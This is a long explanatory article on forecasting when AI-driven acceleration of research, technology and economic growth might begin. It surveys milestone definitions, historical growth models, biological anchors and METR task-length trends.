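# Forecasting when an AI-driven acceleration will begin

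## What would it mean for an AI-driven acceleration to begin?

An AI-driven acceleration is a sustained rise in the rate of technological progress that results from AI systems doing research and development. When these systems do research on AI, they help build their own successors, and progress in AI itself speeds up. People have been trying to predict when such a period will start for about sixty years, and current forecasts range from next year to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the evidence, but much of it arises because forecasters are dating different events.

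### The basic argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

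This argument requires the machine to be good at only one thing, designing machines. An AI that was bad at law and cooking but excellent at AI research would start the same loop, so many current forecasts concern AI research alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and presented about 300 of them with a modern version of the argument that includes numbers. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in under five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

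The weak step in the argument for an explosion is the one from AI doing the research to each round of improvement going faster than the last. Better AI speeds up research, but the next improvement may be harder to find, and testing ideas takes computing hardware as well as intelligence. Progress could therefore keep speeding up, or the effect could die out. An acceleration doesn't require an explosion. If AI doubled the pace of AI research and the pace then stayed at that level, that would still be an acceleration.

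The loop also doesn't need a sharp starting moment. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mostly expected a gradual path. AI tools would first speed up people who still oversee everything (one participant expected a tool that would make coding five times faster). AI would then handle whole sub-tasks under human direction, and eventually run complete research cycles by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that self-improvement has no exact starting moment, but that it is still useful to speak of a time when it has clearly begun. Forecasting a date therefore requires choosing a threshold along that path.

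### Three events that often get one date

"The acceleration" can refer to faster AI research inside AI companies, to faster technology across many fields, or to faster economic growth.

Faster AI research means that a company's models improve more in a year than they used to. Labor uplift and AI-attributable acceleration are easy to confuse. Labor uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work researchers or engineers do in a given time. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a rise in the pace of AI progress that comes from AI doing research work, rather than from the company buying more chips or hiring more people. The second number is usually smaller. Suppose a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding four times faster, the project takes 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 of its old time, so it goes only 1.6 times as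 fast. This is why *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) treats a given acceleration of overall progress as a much bigger deal than a labor uplift of the same size.

Faster technological progress means faster progress in medicine, materials, energy and chips as well as in AI software. AI software is an unusually easy place to start because researchers can test ideas on a computer, whereas testing a drug requires patients and testing a chip design requires a factory. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of automated AI research from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, leaves out the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of its makers, notes that these have longer lead times than software, though a year might be enough for them to matter.

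Faster economic growth also requires people and firms to use the technology enough to measurably raise output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Its historical example is the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption.

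It is unclear whether AI will repeat that lag. Factory owners had to buy motors, but a software company can serve a new model to everyone at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The electrification figure is therefore stronger evidence that a long gap is possible than that AI will have one. The events could also happen in a different order, because wide use of existing AI in offices could raise output somewhat without speeding up research.

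Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right, because the first is predicting when a capability will arrive and the second when its effects will appear.

### The milestones

Because an acceleration is gradual, forecasters mostly date milestones they expect just before or during it. Five of these milestones come up repeatedly.

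| Milestone | The point at which | Event it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | faster AI research, while people still direct it |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | a company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | faster AI research that no longer needs people |
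| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI has roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities (definitions differ) | the ability to speed up technology in many fields |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | the ability to speed up technology in every field |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | the ability to transform the economy |

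The AI Futures Project defines the first two more precisely so that they can be used in calculations. With an AC, a project could remove all its human coders and go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5% of its computing power on the AI coders. A SAR must also match people in "research taste", which means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must match the taste of a project whose researchers are all as skilled as its best one. An AC and a SAR therefore differ mostly in judgment about what to try, and a project could have plenty of code but still few good experiments.

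AGI is the most loosely defined of the five. Sarma and colleagues mainly use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other writers require the mental versatility of a well-educated adult, or the ability to pursue goals without supervision. The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term with narrower ones, including Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below and plan for it, but once they are inside it they cannot agree on when they entered. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems should count as AGI, so by some definitions it has already arrived.

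High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) come from the surveys that Grace and colleagues run. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation.

None of the five is itself an acceleration. To forecast directly when technology will speed up, a forecaster has to specify how much faster progress must become. Ord, for example, counts AI as transformative when, among other things, it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. For the economy, forecasters often use a tenfold rise in the growth rate.

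### Feasible is not the same as adopted

Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" in their definitions of both HLMI and a fully automatable occupation. They defined feasibility more exactly for individual tasks. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it, whether or not the laboratory would choose to.

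Truck driving, for example, becomes fully automatable when a machine could drive trucks better and more cheaply than a person. Most trucks may still have drivers then, because owners have not replaced their vehicles, regulators have not approved the new ones and insurers have not priced coverage for them. FAOL, in the survey's sense, could therefore arrive while nearly everyone is still working.

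Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording excludes the deployment requirement. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, which Grace and colleagues list among the possible reasons for the late FAOL dates.

The gap should be narrower for AC and SAR, because the company that builds the AI is also its first user. It has no customers to persuade, and its staff already know the tools. But even these milestones describe what a company would prefer if it had to choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AC by whether the leading company "would rather fire" its engineers than forgo AI for coding, so a company could reach AC without firing any of them.

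### How to read a forecast

A forecaster who is unsure when the event will happen can assign a probability to each year and to "never", so that the total is 100%. This is a probability distribution, and most published dates are single points on one. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The 10% date is the date by which that chance is 10%, and it matters to anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival. The mode is the most likely year.

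On a lopsided distribution these come far apart. Distributions for AI milestones usually are lopsided, since the event cannot happen before today but could happen very late. For an invented example, let $t$ be the number of years after the start of 2027, and let the chance that the milestone has arrived by then be

$$F(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{t}{5}\right)e^{-t/5}.$$

This is a gamma distribution, the family of curves that Grace and colleagues fit to their respondents' answers. $F$ climbs most steeply at $t = 5$, so the mode falls at the start of 2032. But $F(5)$ is only about 0.26, so the forecaster thinks the event is nearly three times as likely to happen after that date as before it. The median is at $t \approx 8.4$, in the first half of 2035, more than three years after the mode. The 10% date is in 2029 and the 90% date is in 2046. "2029", "2032" and "2035" would all be fair reports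 of this one forecast, but a reader who saw all three would think the forecaster kept changing it.

The most likely year in a forecast can be earlier than the median year. Ord describes the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, held in early 2026 for TED-AI. The mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates.) Readers had already confused these measures when interpreting the group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The scenario showed events in roughly their most likely year, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Months later, several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have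 changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the newspapers had compared the old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings. The forecasters' medians had moved later, but part of the reported delay came from comparing different measures.

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The group's 50% date comes from the averaged curve, so it may differ from the median respondent's answer.

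Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning they apply only if some assumption holds. The HLMI question was conditional on science continuing "without major negative disruption". The November 2026 forecast of a SAR in 2027 by Lifland and colleagues is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get an unconditional forecast, a reader also has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold and what to expect if it doesn't. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody deliberately slows AI development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Questions about how fast technology will advance in the two years after HLMI are conditional in a different way. They take the arrival of HLMI as given, so the answers show how abrupt people expect the change to be but not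 when they expect it.

### What forecasters go on

Each kind of evidence that forecasters use bears more closely on some of the three events than on others. Trends in computing power, test scores and the length of task that AI can complete are evidence about capability. Measurements of labor uplift inside AI companies, and models of automated research that use those measurements as inputs, bear on faster AI research. Some forecasters extrapolate the revenue of AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. Surveys and forecasting platforms can address any of the three events, depending on the question.

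Sarma and colleagues observe that most methods forecast when a capability will arrive, and fewer forecast deployment or wider change. Faster economic growth is therefore the event with the least direct evidence from AI itself, though it has the longest historical record, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

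## Can the history of economic growth tell us when the next acceleration will come?

World economic growth has sped up before. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses historical estimates in which growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the gaps had kept shrinking by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% a year in the 1940s, but it is still around 3%. The record therefore shows repeated accelerations but no simple timetable, and any date drawn from it depends on what kind of curve the forecaster assumes it follows.

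### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows exponentially. If $y$ is the size of an economy and $a$ its growth rate, exponential growth means

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\,y.$$

The growth rate never changes. At 2% a year the economy doubles every 35 years, however large it gets.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\,y^{1+b}, \qquad b > 0.$$

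The growth rate is now $a\,y^{b}$. To find out where this leads, divide both sides by $y^{1+b}$ and integrate from a starting size $y_0$ at time zero:

$$\frac{y_0^{-b} - y^{-b}}{b} = a\,t.$$

As $y$ grows without limit, $y^{-b}$ shrinks to zero, while the left side stays finite. The economy therefore becomes infinite at a definite time,

$$t^* = \frac{1}{a\,b\,y_0^{\,b}} = \frac{1}{b\,g_0},$$

where $g_0 = a\,y_0^{\,b}$ is the growth rate at the start. An economy that starts at 2% a year with $b = 1$ becomes infinite after 50 years. With $b = 0.5$ it takes 100 years, and with $b = 0.1$ it takes 500. The date depends heavily on $b$, which forecasters have to estimate from history.

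No real economy can become infinite, and hardly anyone who uses these equations expects one to. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes two ways output could stay finite. Growth may run into a limit that was previously too distant to matter, so that output levels off in an S-shaped curve. Each trip around a feedback loop also takes time, since a new idea has to raise output before the extra output can pay for more research. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, growth can keep speeding up, but output cannot become infinite by any date.

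We can see the effect of such delays if we apply the rule once a year instead of continuously to the economy that starts at 2% growth with $b = 1$. After 50 years, when the continuous equation gives infinity, this economy is 18 times its original size and growing by 36% a year. The date when the equation reaches infinity is therefore best read as a rough guide to when growth would become extremely fast if nothing got in the way.

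### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known date from a hyperbolic curve passed in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, they reasoned, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. Their best fit was

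$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.990}},$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. This is the hyperbolic equation above with $b \approx 1.01$, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The curve becomes infinite in mid-November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026): 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

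For mid-2025, the formula gives $1.79 \times 10^{11} / 1.37^{0.990}$, or about 131 billion people. The United Nations estimate in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) is 8.23 billion, about one sixteenth of that.

The formula did very well for decades, but its record gave no warning that it would fail. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter only around 1993, and Willms wrote in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was slightly ahead of the curve in 1994. Von Foerster and colleagues had also calculated that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

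People started having fewer children. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, and the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and the UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (IISD, *Global Population to Peak This Century*). The equation had no term for falling birth rates, although its makers had thought about them. Their paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by cutting family size to a little over two children, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha 2026) argues that they never believed in the doomsday and expected some such limit to take hold.

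A recent refit suggests that the curve was also less universal than it looked. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population followed this kind of hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000. That stretch points to infinity in 2030, close to the 1960 answer. But the slower curve that fits the data before 1700 points to the year 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch between them to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which nobody could have found by extending the earlier curve. (He also predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. That looks doubtful, since the UN estimate for mid-2026 is already 8.30 billion, though he uses World Bank figures that run slightly lower.)

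### A series of separate jumps

Economic history may consist of a few long periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last, rather than one smooth acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson fitted this model to estimates of world output going back two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). His preferred version lets each new mode replace the old one either suddenly or gradually.

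| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Because the model dates industry late, it implies that the world is still partway through a slow transition. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and the model implied that the doubling time would fall toward six years. That hasn't happened so far, as world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

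Hanson guessed at the next growth mode by assuming it would resemble the earlier ones. Each mode had a doubling time roughly 140 to 250 times shorter than the one before it, if the growth of animal brains over the last 550 million years counts as the mode before hunting. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to two weeks. The timing is much less clear. If industry multiplies output about as much as hunting or farming did before giving way, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

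Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900. The preferred model then estimated the industrial doubling time almost exactly, at 6.4 years, but put the transition to industry around 2060, forty years later than its estimate from the full data. He concluded that the method is less reliable for dates than for growth rates. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

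His model also implies that economic statistics would give little warning. In his illustration, a new mode that starts in 2041 raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% the year before and by 6% in its first noticeable year, enough to turn 3% growth into about 3.2%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### Adding chance to the curve

Wars, plagues and lucky inventions push an economy off any smooth path, and their effects last. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, therefore added random shocks to the hyperbolic model and fitted it to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In one of twenty sample runs of the same fitted model from the Stone Age, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has still not exploded by 5000 CE. If the model is right, chance alone can move the date of the explosion by thousands of years when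 the starting point is that far back.

Starting from 2019 greatly narrows the range, because the model economy is already large and growing quickly. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of no explosion is 1 in $10^{69}$, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible. These figures account for shocks and uncertainty about the model's fitted numbers, but not for the possibility that history follows some other rule.

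Roodman fitted the model to the data up to each date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. That makes the Industrial Revolution look more like one of Hanson's jumps than a point on a smooth curve. The figures since 1990 have all been surprisingly low. Roodman reads the result as a sign that economic growth is unstable. When he added natural resources to a related model and let growth use them up, output collapsed instead of exploding.

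### How AI could restore the old feedback

Falling birth rates, which made the 1960 forecast fail, probably also explain the low recent figures. Davidson describes a loop that sped up growth before about 1880, in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then birth rates in richer countries began to fall as incomes rose. Extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% per person a year.

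The loop is powerful because every factory can use the same new idea at once, which isn't true of a machine or a worker. Doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of technology, labor, equipment and skills, and produces one unit of output. The first generation invests enough to double all four inputs, so output rises to 4. Because output has quadrupled, the next generation can add four units of each input instead of one. This triples each input from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The loop is much weaker without a growing workforce, because each extra machine adds less output than the last when there are no extra workers to run it.

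AI could restore the feedback loop in which more output leads to more workers. Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any task a worker can do, for less money. The economy could then use its output to build more robots, which would produce more output and more ideas. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that society can accumulate computing power per person, which it cannot do with human brains. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *1960* (2019) that slower population growth cancelled the growth explosion and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers.

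Davidson calls growth above 30% a year "explosive". A wide range of standard growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers at nearly all tasks, even if new ideas keep getting harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also finds support in the economics literature for the plausibility of hyperbolic growth, but notes that views differ widely.

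Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of growth above 30% and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. This estimate assumes that the feedback loop behind past acceleration never stopped. If it stopped around 1880 and only AI can restart it, the next acceleration would begin when machines can replace workers and firms actually use them. That date is close to the arrival of HLMI plus the time needed for adoption, and past growth data can't predict either one.

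### Objections and replies

Nobody measured world output in 10,000 BCE, so Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars is an estimate of four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Small differences in such data can greatly change the predicted date. A hyperbola that Hanson fitted to his own series became infinite in 2004, compared with 2026 for von Foerster, 2030 for Yakovenko and 2047 for Roodman. Some evidence for the feedback loop doesn't depend on these figures. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as we would expect if more people produce more ideas. But five regions are a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

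There have been few past transitions. Hanson's estimate for the next growth mode rests on three ratios, including the one from animal brains. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that the broad record fits either continuous acceleration or a succession of new modes. With so few cases, any average for the time between jumps is close to a guess. Davidson replies that growth rates of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were both unprecedented, so a rule that growth cannot leave its past range would have failed twice. That is a good argument against ruling out 30% growth, but it gives no reason to expect such growth in any particular decade.

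Growth per person in the United States has stayed near 2% a year since about 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics and computers arrived, so a skeptic can fairly ask why AI should be different. The broken loop between output and population explains the steady growth, because none of those inventions could replace workers in general and so none made the workforce grow with output. Davidson considers another explanation, that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. He thinks this less likely, because in several models growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output. Without advanced AI, growth may not stay steady either. In the models he finds most plausible, steady growth depended on a growing number of researchers, so it should slow as population growth does.

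Researchers also dispute how much the explosive result depends on its assumptions. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, argues in *The Limits to Explosive Growth* that it depends on a knife edge. Growth eventually settles down if doubling all the machines, including the machine workers, slightly less than doubles output, but races to infinity if it slightly more than doubles output. Davidson finds a similar problem in many models of steady growth, which need some quantity to have exactly the right value. The disagreement is therefore about which side of the edge an automated economy would be on. Better technology makes explosive growth more likely, while any essential task that still needs people, or any input such as land or energy that cannot grow fast enough, makes it less likely.

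Davidson puts the chance that such bottlenecks would prevent 30% growth at less than half. He notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, although it did this by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Overall, he estimates a chance of more than 10% that explosive growth happens by 2100. He gets this by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows. He made this estimate in 2021, before ChatGPT, and based the first probability on surveys and estimates of the computing power that human-level AI would need. He also thought explosive growth was unlikely before about 2041 because economic statistics showed no early signs of it. In Hanson's illustration, however, those signs appear only a year or so before the change.

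## What do trends in computing power and task length predict?

If the next acceleration depends on machines that can replace workers, trends in AI itself should be a better guide to its date than the history of economic growth. But a trend only gives a date once someone has chosen a threshold. If a quantity now stands at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a threshold $H^*$ after

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

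months. Forecasters can measure $H_0$ and $d$, at least roughly, but they have to argue for $H^*$. They have mostly applied this method to two quantities, the computation used to train an AI model and the length of task that a model can complete.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology.

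The comparison that gives the least computation is with one person growing up. If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become a skilled adult, the total is $10^{24}$ operations. The comparison that gives the most is with the whole of evolution. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals alive at a typical moment did about $10^{25}$ operations a second. Over a billion years, that comes to roughly $10^{41}$ operations.

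For estimates between these extremes, Cotra imagined a neural network about as powerful as a brain and used results from machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. The answer depends on how long the network has to work before it gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback takes a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times more computation.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
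|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain, from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short | feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium | feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long | feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems over a billion years | 10% |

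Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

Cotra then estimated when each amount of computation would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it hit a ceiling of 1% of GDP. While all three trends last, affordable training would grow tenfold roughly every 2.6 years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so at that pace their dates are more than forty years apart. The weighted average of all the anchors had a median of about 2050.

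Two years later Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because AI had progressed quickly. Cotra had also come to think that an AI that was very good at AI research might be enough to start a transformation, and that it could probably learn those skills from tasks with quick feedback.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the amount of computation used by evolution is very weak evidence of how much a completely different design would need. The record so far lends this objection some support. Google's language model PaLM used more than $10^{24}$ operations in 2022, so AI has passed the lifetime anchor without a transformation, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight. The other anchors are so far apart that nearly any date this century would fit one of them.

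### How METR measures task length

Forecasters would rather extrapolate what AI can do than the computing power that goes into it. In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a way to measure this. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person.

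To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

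An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to assuming that the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length $t$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $\beta$ describes how sharply it falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the odds are even, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$.

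*tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's first time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

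A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

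### How fast the horizon has grown

Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached around 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

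| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using original estimates for the oldest models) |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time in the middle row is now 4.3 months. Part of the drop from 165 to 131 days came from remeasuring old models, which lowered the estimated task length for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised it for GPT-5 by 55%. On both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter when the earliest models are left out.

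The faster rates call for caution partly because multiplying task length by the same amount may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the difficulty of METR's tasks vary freely with their length instead of assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

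Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour in early 2025, which probably makes the doubling time since 2023 look shorter than it should. But growth stayed fast afterwards. A year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, or roughly one doubling every three months. Given the margin of error on that 12-hour figure, the doubling time could be anywhere from about two months to five.

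Human completion times are another source of error. METR leaves failed human attempts out when it calculates a task's length, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the tasks are twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

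### Has progress in AI capabilities sped up?

The choice between seven months and four depends partly on whether the faster rate is real. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested this on four measures of capability, including METR's 50% horizon.

Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Such an index is needed because no one benchmark lasts long: early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI built the third measure, a mathematics index, with a formula that shows how scores from different tests can share a scale. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

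$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the answers at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both. The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

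Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve only to the scores of models released before a cutoff, then used the curve to predict the scores of later models. It moved the cutoff forward one model at a time and judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. This test is stricter than fitting the whole history at once, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

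Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so the exact current rate of progress is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies have not trained for, or because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

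Capabilities in mathematics and programming accelerated. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) because computers can check answers automatically, and Epoch AI warns that capabilities in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The acceleration is also not evidence that AI is causing faster progress, because people developed the new training methods and companies put more computing power into them.

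### The test is running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if some tasks are too hard for it. The enlarged test has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people have been timed on only five of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts five tasks of 16 hours or more.

METR's estimates of the task length that AI models can handle have become much less precise. In January 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% range from about 3 to 12 hours. A month later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

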